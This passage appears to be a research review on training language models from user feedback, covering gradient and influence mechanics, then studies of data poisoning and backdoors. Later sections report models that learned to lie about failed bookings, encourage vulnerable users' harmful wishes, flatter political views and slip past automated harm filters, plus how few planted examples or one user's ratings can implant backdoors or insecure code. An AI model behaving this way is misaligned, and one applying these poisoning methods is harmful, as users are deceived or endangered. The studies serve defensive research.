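Wang and colleagues attribute SPIN's decline to its fixed set of satisfying answers, whose training signal weakens as the model fits them. A simpler explanation may be that WildChat's answers, which came from older ChatGPT models, were worse than what Qwen2.5 could already write. They would then make poor targets and useful negative examples regardless of what users thought of them. DRIFT's results on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rather than users had judged the answers, fit this explanation. DRIFT gained 2.3 points there with the smaller model and 4.2 with the larger one, compared with 3.0 and 3.3 when trained on real user complaints. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the training method.

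### Whether the feedback improves models

Liu and colleagues found that user feedback is a noisy training signal, partly because it is hard to detect. In conversations they had labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Prompts that drew praise also tended to be slightly more toxic, because some users praised the model for complying with improper requests.

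They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that WildChat users had complained about, and trained Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on the results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, Vicuna scored 6.86 when trained on rewrites that took the complaint into account and 6.38 when trained on fresh answers to the same requests. On WildBench, the complaint-based version scored 23.4, below both the version trained on fresh answers (28.0) and Vicuna before this training (26.0). This may be because WildBench requests are already precise, and training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes.

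Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the evaluation is at fault. They asked models to revise real answers with and without the user's feedback. The feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Yet when only the version with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred it in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small one's. The judge tended to favour polished style over substantive corrections. Benchmarks that rely on AI judges, including the two that Liu and colleagues used, may therefore understate how much feedback helps.

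The real-data result is weaker than it looks because the automated check tested whether a revision addressed the feedback, which favours a model that was given the feedback. The check also agreed poorly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The synthetic test, in which the researchers planted known errors in good answers, is more convincing. Feedback that explained the fix raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%. Feedback that said only that something was wrong also helped. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised individual answers and did not train a model on the feedback.

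Jin and colleagues trained models on this feedback. They tested the models on conversations held back from training, with an AI judge simulating the user's judgement. The model trained on rewrites guided by user feedback beat ChatGPT's original answers in 52.0% of comparisons, against 46.3% for a model trained on rewrites that ignored the feedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test, the two were almost level, at 35.2% and 34.7%. So the feedback helped the model more with meeting these users' preferences than with answering well in general. The data also needed heavy cleaning. Without a quality filter, training gained only about 3 points on either kind of test, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 points with one. Feedback from 1,268 users also produced a better model than the same amount from 10 users.

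The best argument for user feedback is that the usual alternative, paid annotation, also relies on a small, selected group. Annotators follow a company's guidelines, and Han and colleagues point out that their judgements may not match what ordinary users care about. Users know what they were trying to do, and they notice when the code fails to run.

A complaint is most useful to a shared model when it concerns something that would be a mistake for anyone. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real feedback, it judged that only 47.9% should apply to everyone who asks the same question. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The correction is right for that user, but a model trained on it could start omitting cheese from everyone's pasta recipes.

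## How one extreme example can outweigh many ordinary ones

How much a single example changes a model depends on the size of the example's gradient, which depends first of all on the loss.

### Error and surprise

Suppose a model predicts a number, such as the rating a user will give, and trains on the squared loss ½(ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the prediction and y the true value. The gradient with respect to the prediction is ŷ − y, so its size grows with the error and has no upper limit. If 999 ratings are each one point above the prediction and a recording fault puts one more 1,000 points below it, a training step on all 1,000 ratings lowers the prediction, even though 99.9% of them are above it. The faulty rating contributes a gradient of 1,000, while the others contribute −999 in total.

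The next-token loss, also known as cross-entropy, limits the gradient that any one token can produce on the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, the gradient on that token's logit has size 1 − p. This gradient is 99 times as large for a token given a probability of 0.01 as for one given 0.99, but it can never exceed 1. When the probability falls from 0.01 to one in a million, the loss triples to 13.8, while the gradient rises only from 0.99 to just under 1. A chart of losses therefore exaggerates the influence of the most surprising examples.

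The limit applies only to the logit gradient. In the model's last layer, the gradient on the weights is the logit gradient multiplied by the features, which are the numbers the model uses to represent the text so far. Features ten times as large therefore give a weight gradient ten times as large at the same p. Most language models rescale their features in every layer, which narrows these differences but doesn't remove them.

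Length adds to the effect when the loss is a sum over tokens. If the gradients of an answer's tokens all point the same way, the total gradient of a 2,000-token answer is 20 times as large as that of a 100-token answer. If their directions are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the ratio is about √20, or 4.5.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, measured how a token's probability affects training in a 7-billion-parameter model learning logic puzzles. The size of a token's gradient over all the model's weights was roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Updating the model only on tokens with a probability below 25% produced a result that closely resembled an update on all tokens. It also changed the probabilities of high-probability tokens more than training on those tokens directly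 did. A full update should have made all tokens from well-rewarded answers more likely, but among those that already had a probability above 75%, slightly fewer than half became more likely. Giving unlikely tokens less weight improved a smaller model's puzzle results by 35.9%, so their dominance was harmful in this case.

The pattern can reverse when training reuses old data. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) points out that Yang and colleagues made two updates per batch of answers. With 16 updates per batch, the model drifts from the version that generated the answers, and the training method ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much. Most of the ignored tokens are unlikely ones, so likely tokens come to dominate the updates.

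*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning updates unlikely tokens only weakly. This is compatible with a single unlikely example causing a large update, because a model that writes its own answers rarely produces such examples. It produces an option of probability p in a share p of its attempts, so the option's average effect is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for an option at either 1% or 99%. Over 100 attempts, the rare option produces about one large update and the common one about 99 small ones. In supervised fine-tuning on code that users wrote themselves, rarity doesn't offset the large updates in this way, because the model's probabilities don't limit how often people write surprising code.

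Larger batches dilute these jolts more slowly when the gradients have infinite variance. *Study of Training Dynamics for Memory-Constrained Fine-Tuning* (2025) estimated a tail index for the gradients in its fine-tuning runs and found it below 2 in all of them, which implies infinite variance. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found heavy-tailed errors in the batch gradients of a 4-billion-parameter language model. Halving the error of the average gradient takes a batch four times as large if the variance is finite, but eight times as large if the tail index is, for example, 1.5.

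### Rewards standardised within a group

An extreme reward can have the same effect as an extreme error, because it scales the gradient. The group scoring described earlier belongs to a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In symbols, attempt i gets the score

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The policy gradient uses each attempt's advantage in place of its reward. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of 64 attempts succeeds and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 1/64 and the standard deviation is √63/64, or about 0.124. The success then gets an advantage of √63, about +7.9, and each failure gets −1/√63, about −0.13, so the success has as much weight as all 63 failures together. If half the attempts had succeeded, each success would get +1 and each failure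 −1.

Without the division, the success would score 0.98 instead of +7.9. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dividing enlarges the scores in such a lopsided group almost threefold with 8 attempts and up to tenfold with 64 to 128.

Standardising limits the effect of extreme rewards. In a group of 64, no advantage can exceed about 7.9, so a reward of 1,000 among zeros counts no more than a reward of 1. But an extreme reward still shrinks the differences between the other attempts' advantages. If the other 63 rewards lie between 0 and 1, a reward of 1,000 raises the standard deviation to about 124. The best and worst of the 63 then have advantages no more than about 0.008 apart, so the model learns almost nothing from the differences between them.

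A high score for a lone success is useful when the success is genuine. If a model solves a hard mathematics problem once in 64 attempts and a program has checked the answer, that attempt provides most of the useful information in the group. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), dividing by the group's standard deviation in effect changes the goal of training from the success rate p to 2 arcsin √p. The slope of this function, 1/√(p(1 − p)), measures how much a small improvement in p counts. It is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 8 at one success in 64, so an extra percentage point counts about four times as much on the hard task as on one the model solves half the time. The slope is also about 8 at 63 successes in 64, where the one failure gets a score of −7.9.

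The same arithmetic amplifies mistakes in the reward. Suppose a model fails all 64 attempts, and the grader wrongly passes 1% of failures. In 34% of these groups, the grader passes exactly one attempt, and that wrong answer gets +7.9. A reward model trained on a few users' ratings probably makes more errors than a program that checks arithmetic, so the risk is greater with user feedback. Groups in which the rewards barely differ have a similar problem. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, after the division, the minimum noise in the gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards.

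Luck in the outcome can also distort training. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) examines models that predict the probability of an uncertain event and are rewarded with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Suppose an event occurs 80% of the time and two attempts predict 75% and 85%. The higher prediction's reward is 0.13 larger when the event occurs and 0.51 smaller when it doesn't. Over many events these differences nearly cancel, as they should for two predictions equally far from the truth. Standardising the rewards, which includes dividing by their standard deviation, turns each pair into +1 and −1 regardless of the size of the gap. The higher prediction then gets +1 80% of the time, and the model becomes overconfident. The paper finds that leaving out the division removes nearly all of this bias.

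GRPO's original form also averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, so each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 200. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes, this favours long wrong answers over short ones.

### Leaving an example out

The gradient shows how hard an example pulls at one step, but later steps may reinforce or undo the change. Influence measures what remains. For a behaviour f of the finished model, such as the probability of a particular answer, the influence of example zᵢ is

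f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ)

where θ₋ᵢ are the weights after training without zᵢ. Measuring this directly is expensive. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test of 50 training examples that took 2,550 runs of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each removal needed 50 runs with different random seeds, because chance differences between runs can hide the effect of one example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) likewise found a clear leave-one-out signal only after averaging over many runs.

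Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

The first gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights would change f. H, the Hessian, is a matrix of the average loss's curvature, and it measures how strongly the whole dataset constrains the weights in each direction. The last factor is the example's gradient. An example therefore has a large influence on a behaviour if its gradient is large and points in a direction that affects that behaviour and that other data constrain only weakly. Examples on rare topics often meet the last condition.

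The formula is easy to check on an average. Suppose 1,000 answers have an average length of 100 words, and one of them has 10,100 words. The formula predicts that removing it lowers the average by 10 words, and the actual drop is 10.01.

Influence estimates are less reliable for neural networks because the derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss. Companies usually stop training earlier, and many different sets of weights may fit the data equally well. In practice, the estimates describe how the finished model would respond to a small change that keeps it close to its present state, which can differ from the result of retraining it. *f-INE* (2025) found that common influence scores changed when only the order of the training data was changed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effects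 of deleting examples or giving them more weight.

Influence scores can also miss examples that matter only as a group, as *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges. Removing all the WildChat conversations that repeated the Blockman Go template might noticeably change a model's style, even if removing any one of them would change almost nothing. To find out whether one user dominates a model, it is therefore safer to leave out everything from that user at once.

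Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores directly in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models with and without the text that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm that the models had learned it from that text. They then checked whether that text received high influence scores. On average the highest-scoring examples were relevant, but many didn't contain the pattern or fact itself. They had scaled all gradients to the same length, because otherwise a few very large ones would have dominated the scores.

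### How concentrated influence is

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scanned millions of training passages to estimate their influence on each answer they studied, using models with up to 52 billion parameters. The highest scores mostly followed a power law. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the answer.

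But no single passage was decisive. On their scale, a score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. For the eight answers they plotted for the largest model, no passage reached 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The percentages are also rough, because they leave out negative influence, which may cancel much of the positive. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar spread in models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. For example, the top 5% of documents accounted for 20% of the positive influence.

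These figures are for pretraining on enormous collections of text. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller, so one example can matter more. *Small edits, large models* (2026) measured the influence of 236 documents, about half of them Wikipedia edits by animal advocates. In each of five runs with the data in a different order, the ten documents with the most influence on questions about animal welfare were all advocacy edits. For general questions about the same subjects, the edits made up about half of the top ten, as chance would predict. Averaging influence over all behaviours would have hidden this dominance on one topic.

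Online learning makes an example's influence harder to define, because the example also affects which data the model collects next. Suppose a user praises a joke. After the update the model jokes more often, and later users react to those jokes. To measure the effect of the praise, one can remove it and either keep the later conversations as they were or let the model trained without it have new ones. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) gives an example in which the two calculations have opposite signs, and proves that the result of the second can't in general be determined from the logged data.

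Including the change in later data may sometimes make little practical difference to influence estimates. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots and compared influence estimates with the effect of actually removing data. For one robot, the correlation between the two was 0.192 when the estimates included the change in later data and 0.191 when they didn't. For the other, it was 0.218 either way. But these correlations are low, and the test covered only two rounds of training. Time mattered more in a lunar-landing game, where some examples that seemed harmful in the short term proved helpful after further rounds.

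### Outliers that pull in opposite directions

Outliers can have a strong effect even when their gradients cancel. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained an image classifier on small photographs and recorded which examples' losses changed most at each step. Many of these examples belonged to pairs of groups that shared a conspicuous feature but had different labels, such as planes and other objects against a bright sky.

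Early in training, the network learns to use sky as a quick clue to planes. Strengthening this link lowers the loss on planes but raises it on birds, so the network settles where the two effects balance. As training continues, the network's response to sky grows, and each step overshoots the balance point by more. The loss on planes jumps while the loss on the other objects falls, and then the reverse happens. These swings barely affect the average loss at first, because most photographs have no bright sky. Eventually they become so large that the overall loss spikes, and the network either relies less on sky or moves to a quite different set of weights.

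A model with one weight w shows why the size of the feature matters. Suppose 1% of examples have a feature of size x, half of them with target +1 and half with target −1, and the model predicts wx with the squared loss. The two groups balance at w = 0. If w is slightly off, a step with learning rate η changes it to

w × (1 − 0.01ηx²)

Consider a feature with value x and weight w, trained with a learning rate of η = 0.6. When x = 10, each step multiplies w by 0.4, so w shrinks toward zero. When x = 20, each step multiplies w by −1.4, so w changes sign and grows in magnitude every time. Doubling the feature's value makes the model unstable, even though only 1% of the data has that feature.

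Rosenfeld and Risteski distinguish these signals from random noise, which a network gradually learns to ignore. The network keeps using opposing signals because each helps it predict part of the data. The researchers also found them in text, where a colon may come before either the word "the" or a new line. The study didn't examine user data, but that data could well contain similar pairs. For instance, a short message such as "ok" might mean "continue" from some people and "stop" from others. If such pairs exist, removing only one half of a pair as outliers would leave nothing to counter the other half's effect on the model.

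### What Adam does with a spike

So far a gradient twice as large has meant a step twice as large. Adam, the optimiser that most language-model training uses, breaks this link. For each parameter it keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then moves the parameter by η × m/√v. This formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and a correction that matters only early in training. The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

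Suppose a parameter trained with Adam has had gradients near zero for a long time, and then one huge gradient G arrives. Then m is 0.1G and √v is √0.001 × G, or about 0.032G. The ratio m/√v is about 3.2, so the parameter moves by about 3.2 learning rates, whether G is a thousand or a million times the usual size. Adam therefore limits the effect of a spike, but still gives it a larger step than a steady gradient, which would move the parameter by one learning rate per step.

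After the spike, the parameter keeps moving in the same direction because m fades by only 10% per step. If no other gradients intervene, it moves about 32 times the learning rate in total. The spike also raises v, which shrinks the later updates that could correct this movement. If ordinary gradients have size 1 and the spike had size 1,000, √v rises from 1 to about 32, and ordinary gradients then move the parameter about a thirtieth as far as before. The excess in v takes almost 700 steps to halve.

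Developers of language models often set β₂ to 0.95 instead. An isolated spike then moves the parameter by only 0.45 learning rates, and the excess it leaves in v halves in about 14 steps. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) finds that the mismatch between the two averages' memory lengths governs sudden jumps in the loss. Calm periods can also set off a jump, because v shrinks along with the gradients and the effective learning rate η/√v rises, according to *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025).

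With Adam, then, whether a gradient is extreme depends on the parameter's earlier gradients. Even a gradient of 0.001 produces a step of 3.2 times the learning rate if the earlier ones were far smaller. A parameter that matters mainly for an obscure programming library may get its largest updates from interactions with the few people who use it.

Adam doesn't protect against an outlier within a batch, because it uses only the batch's average gradient. If 999 examples have a gradient of +1 and one has −2,000, the average is about −1, and Adam moves the parameter in the direction that reduces the outlier's loss. Preventing this requires limiting the size of each example's gradient before averaging, or using a more robust average.

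### Four outliers with the same gradient

Suppose a coding model is completing a call to a payments library and gives the function name "charge" a probability of 99% and "bill" 1%. Four users, working in identical-looking files, change "charge" to "bill" and keep the edit. If the model's developer fine-tunes it on these edits, each edit produces the same gradient, with a magnitude of 0.99 on the logit for "bill".

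| Kind of outlier | Why the user wrote "bill" | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Misread the documentation | Nothing |
| Attack | Wants the model to recommend a function that steals card details | Nothing |
| Rare valid case | Maintains an old system where only "bill" works | To use "bill" in that old system |
| Changed world | The library renamed the function this morning | To use "bill" from now on |

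In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) found that gradient size mostly showed when a small model was learning and revealed little about what it learned. Nautiyal planted a habit in the model by rewarding it, early in training, for answering a nonsense word with another nonsense word. Ranking the training steps by gradient size alone found the steps with planted rewards at more than four times the rate of chance. On two of three runs, this matched or beat the best method that looked for the habit itself. But among the early steps where training had changed the model, every method did about as well as random guessing.

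To tell the four users apart, a company needs evidence from outside the gradient, such as whether the code ran, which version of the library the project uses and what else the account has sent. Time also helps, because if the library has really changed, many unconnected users will soon make the same edit, while the old system will keep producing it at a low rate. But on the first morning there may be only one edit of each kind, and a rule that discards large gradients would reject all four. Waiting for more users to agree is safer, but an attacker can fake that agreement by making the same edit from many accounts.

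## What a small minority of users can teach a model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why many people regard training on user feedback as low-risk. One is the belief that even an attacker with many accounts cannot change a popular model, because millions of other users outweigh them. This follows from averaging the loss over all ratings, which gives a user with 200 of 20 million ratings a weight of only 0.001%.

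A small group of users with little weight in the training data will have a small effect on the model only if three conditions hold. Each example must change the model by about the same amount. Other users' examples must cover the same situations, so that they counteract the group's influence. And a user's influence must depend on their share of the data, not on the number of examples they supply.

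All three hold in the earlier example of a model that learns a single answer length. If heavy users sent only 2% of the messages instead of 71.6%, the learned length would be 108 words, barely more than the 100 that light users want. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove a general version. If a small share ε of the data is bad and the loss is smooth around a well-defined minimum, the weights shift in proportion to ε, and the loss on good data usually rises in proportion to ε². Bad data that makes up 1% of the total then does a hundredth of the damage it would do at 10%. In the language models they trained, the damage still depended on the share, but it followed a different power of ε, which changed with model size and training time. Dilution therefore protects a model's overall quality, but it gives much less protection against a change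 that affects only certain users or subjects.

### How training amplifies a small share

Examples already differ in the size of their gradients, and later stages of training can widen the gap. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) planted preference pairs in two public datasets to make a model mention a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola, favorably or unfavorably. This technique is known as data poisoning. The planted pairs made up about 1% of one dataset and 5% of the other.

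A reward model trained on clean data preferred the attacker's kind of answer to the one people had originally chosen in 22% of cases. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, this rose to 88%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers stayed at 71.8%, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

The language model then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the language model trained on the picks. If a share p of the answers are the kind the attacker wants, and the reward model always prefers those, their share among the picks is

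1 − (1 − p)³²

so 1% becomes 28%. A real reward model is less consistent, but in most of the experiments a single round could double how often the model produced the attacker's kind of answer, and further rounds usually raised the rate again.

### Targeting 2% of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns from users who reward harmful answers. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model on both with one pass of KTO. They repeated this process with the updated model until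 the ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event | Apparent success, when the booking tool had failed out of their sight | To claim that the booking had gone through, or to steer the user away from it |
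| Advice on trying something risky | The advice, if they went ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and became more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. At this stage every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, so the behaviour came from the reward, not from the mix of users.

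The researchers then changed the mix of users in the therapy-style chats. Vulnerable users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The rest, whose profiles described them as independent, rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while treating the others well. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would disappear if that share were smaller.

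Whether the model can tell the groups apart makes the difference. Let q be the share of vulnerable users. If the model can't distinguish them, it has to treat everyone alike, and encouragement pays only if

q × (reward gained per vulnerable user) > (1 − q) × (reward lost per other user)

At q = 2%, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. If the model can recognise vulnerable users, it can encourage only them and avoid the loss from other users. A small q may then slow the learning, but encouraging vulnerable users still produces a net gain.

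Even an unreliable cue helps. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and 90% of them write in a certain way, compared with 1% of other users. Vulnerable users then make up 65% of the people who write that way. Encouraging everyone who writes that way therefore produces a net gain, even if the loss per ordinary user is somewhat larger than the gain per vulnerable one.

The cue a model uses to identify vulnerable users can also be irrelevant to the harm. In one variant, the two groups were equal in size and their profiles differed only in favourite colour. The model learned to encourage the people who liked red, and learned this faster than when the profiles described them as gullible. In another variant, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and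 20% of conversations with other users.

Keeping only the extreme conversations probably also increased the minority's influence. Only the top 6.25% of conversations counted as positive examples, so if every conversation with a vulnerable user had earned a top rating, these users would have supplied 32% of the positive examples from 2% of the conversations. The vulnerable users had no more conversations each than other users, so giving every user equal weight would have changed nothing.

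The simulated users are the weakest part of the evidence. The booking tool always failed, and Williams and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic for risky actions to reliably lead to better ratings. They argue that the danger is real as long as a small fraction of people rate answers this way, which is plausible. But real people are probably less consistent than a language model simulating a gullible user, and noisier ratings would make the pattern harder to learn.

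### Why average metrics miss this

Suppose the model encourages 90% of vulnerable users and 0.5% of the rest. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the overall rate is only 2.3%. Someone who reads 100 random conversations will see two with vulnerable users on average, and has a 13% chance of seeing none. An A/B test might favour the new model, because vulnerable users give it better ratings and nobody else notices a difference.

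Benchmarks are even less likely to reveal the problem, since their prompts rarely contain the cue. Williams and colleagues ran one test of toxic language and two of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Scores often did not change even for models trained entirely on users who rewarded harm. When only 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the model's scores were the same as before training.

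A more promising check is to have a language model look for harm in conversations like those used in training. This worked for the therapy-style chats and political questions, where the harm was obvious, but often failed for the subtler behaviour in the other two settings. Only the company can run this check, because outsiders don't have the training conversations.

### Safety training and automated judges

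Mixing general safety examples into every cycle was not very effective, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. They hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy-style chats but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The examples came from ordinary safety datasets, so they probably did little to correct how the model treated people with a particular profile.

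The researchers also used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to identify and remove conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. They tried having it judge conversations with a general question about harm, a written set of principles and a five-point scale. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best everywhere.

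Filtering backfired in the booking setting. The model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge often missed this, although it was given the tool's error messages and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. In the therapy-style chats and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful because it could learn from borderline ones that the judge let through.

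### One user's ratings

The simulated users in those experiments were not trying to change the model. Hillel and colleagues (revised 2026) tested whether one ordinary user could do so deliberately, only by writing prompts and rating answers. They used KTO to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 rated answers. The simulated attacker supplied 10% of these, and the rest came from a public feedback dataset.

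In one experiment, the attacker's ratings favoured a false claim about an invented animal. Before training, the model picked this claim over a correct statement 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

Random guessing would give 50%, so the weaker version made the model unsure more than it taught the model a false belief. The effect also mostly disappeared in open-ended questions. With 2,000 examples and a 10% share, the model went back to its original answers about both the animal and false financial news. In a preliminary test where the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, the model gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time.

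An insecure way of writing code was easier to teach, and it appeared in 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows than to make it accept a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. Providers of coding assistants should be more concerned about the insecure code result than the one involving an invented animal.

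The results with DPO were much weaker, although the researchers describe them as comparable. The model gave the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones.

The researchers also varied the amount of ordinary feedback. Before training, the model chose the false financial news 34% of the time. After training on 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, it chose the false news 73% of the time. One person could plausibly supply 100 ratings, which is more than all the dislikes in the Tencent logs. Because users rarely give explicit feedback, an account that rates constantly can supply a far larger share of the ratings than of the conversations.

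### Count against share

The ordinary ratings were mostly about other subjects, so they did little to oppose the planted ones. A simple case shows why the number of planted examples can then matter more than their share. Suppose a parameter affects only answers about one subject, and only the planted examples concern that subject. Training makes one pass through the data with plain gradient descent, a learning rate of η and batches of B examples. If there are k planted examples, each with gradient g, they move the parameter by about

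η × k × g / B

The total number of examples, N, doesn't appear because more ordinary data only adds training steps that don't change this parameter. The share matters again if ordinary examples also pull the parameter back.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in pretraining. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. The documents were designed to make the model write gibberish only after a particular trigger phrase, a behaviour known as a backdoor. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

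In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on the attack's success. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the International AI Safety Report of 2025 presents this finding as evidence that larger datasets do not dilute the risk.

When a batch contained many planted examples, the attack needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack may only work after the model has trained on planted examples in a certain number of separate steps. If so, a user who gives the same feedback over many update cycles could have more effect than one who gives it all at once.

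*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) separately varied the number of planted examples and their share of the data in 161 fine-tuning runs. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 planted examples, even when they made up 49% of the data.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a single artificial neuron trained on data in which a share π of the examples is planted. If the neuron's features are fixed, the trigger strength needed is proportional to π^(−1/2). If it learns its own features, as modern networks do, the strength needed is proportional to π^(−1/4), so cutting the share to a hundredth requires a trigger about three times as strong, instead of ten times. Accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't change to first order in π, so an accuracy test is likely to miss the attack. The theory helps explain why small shares work.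 But it requires a fixed share for a trigger of fixed strength, so it doesn't explain why the number of planted examples needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows.

Clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up such habits from this kind of data. A copy of the original model, trained on only these lists, never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

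The likely reason is contrast. In the first dataset the name and the number task always appeared together, so nothing linked the habit to the name in particular. The added lists had the same task without the name or the habit. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, where the strength of the habit when the name appears is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ is the number of planted examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q is the similarity between the clean and planted tasks, from 0 to 1. With their illustrative constants (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and 5,000 planted examples, L is 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 76% if they come from the same task, but leaves it at 3% if they are unrelated.

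Most chatbot users make similar requests, so they could provide this kind of contrast for a small group with a recognisable feature. But the number of planted examples and their share of the data both mattered. One model needed about 500 planted lists among 100,000 clean ones, and when the share was so low that the average batch held less than one planted example, adding more clean data weakened the effect.

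The share of poisoned data may matter more in preference training, which is closer to learning from a thumbs-up. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a universal backdoor. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis that found that misleading a model through a fixed preference dataset may take a large number of planted pairs. Baumgärtner and colleagues succeeded by poisoning 1% of the data, but they only wanted the model to mention a name with a particular sentiment. A narrow change probably needs less data than one that has to work for every request.

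Clean data can also undo some of the damage. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing in clean data can weaken poisoning, but only if the defender has enough trusted data. A company that trains mainly on what its users send may not have enough.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to the largest deployed models. Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is a much simpler target than stealing data, and that the largest model in the study was far smaller than frontier models.

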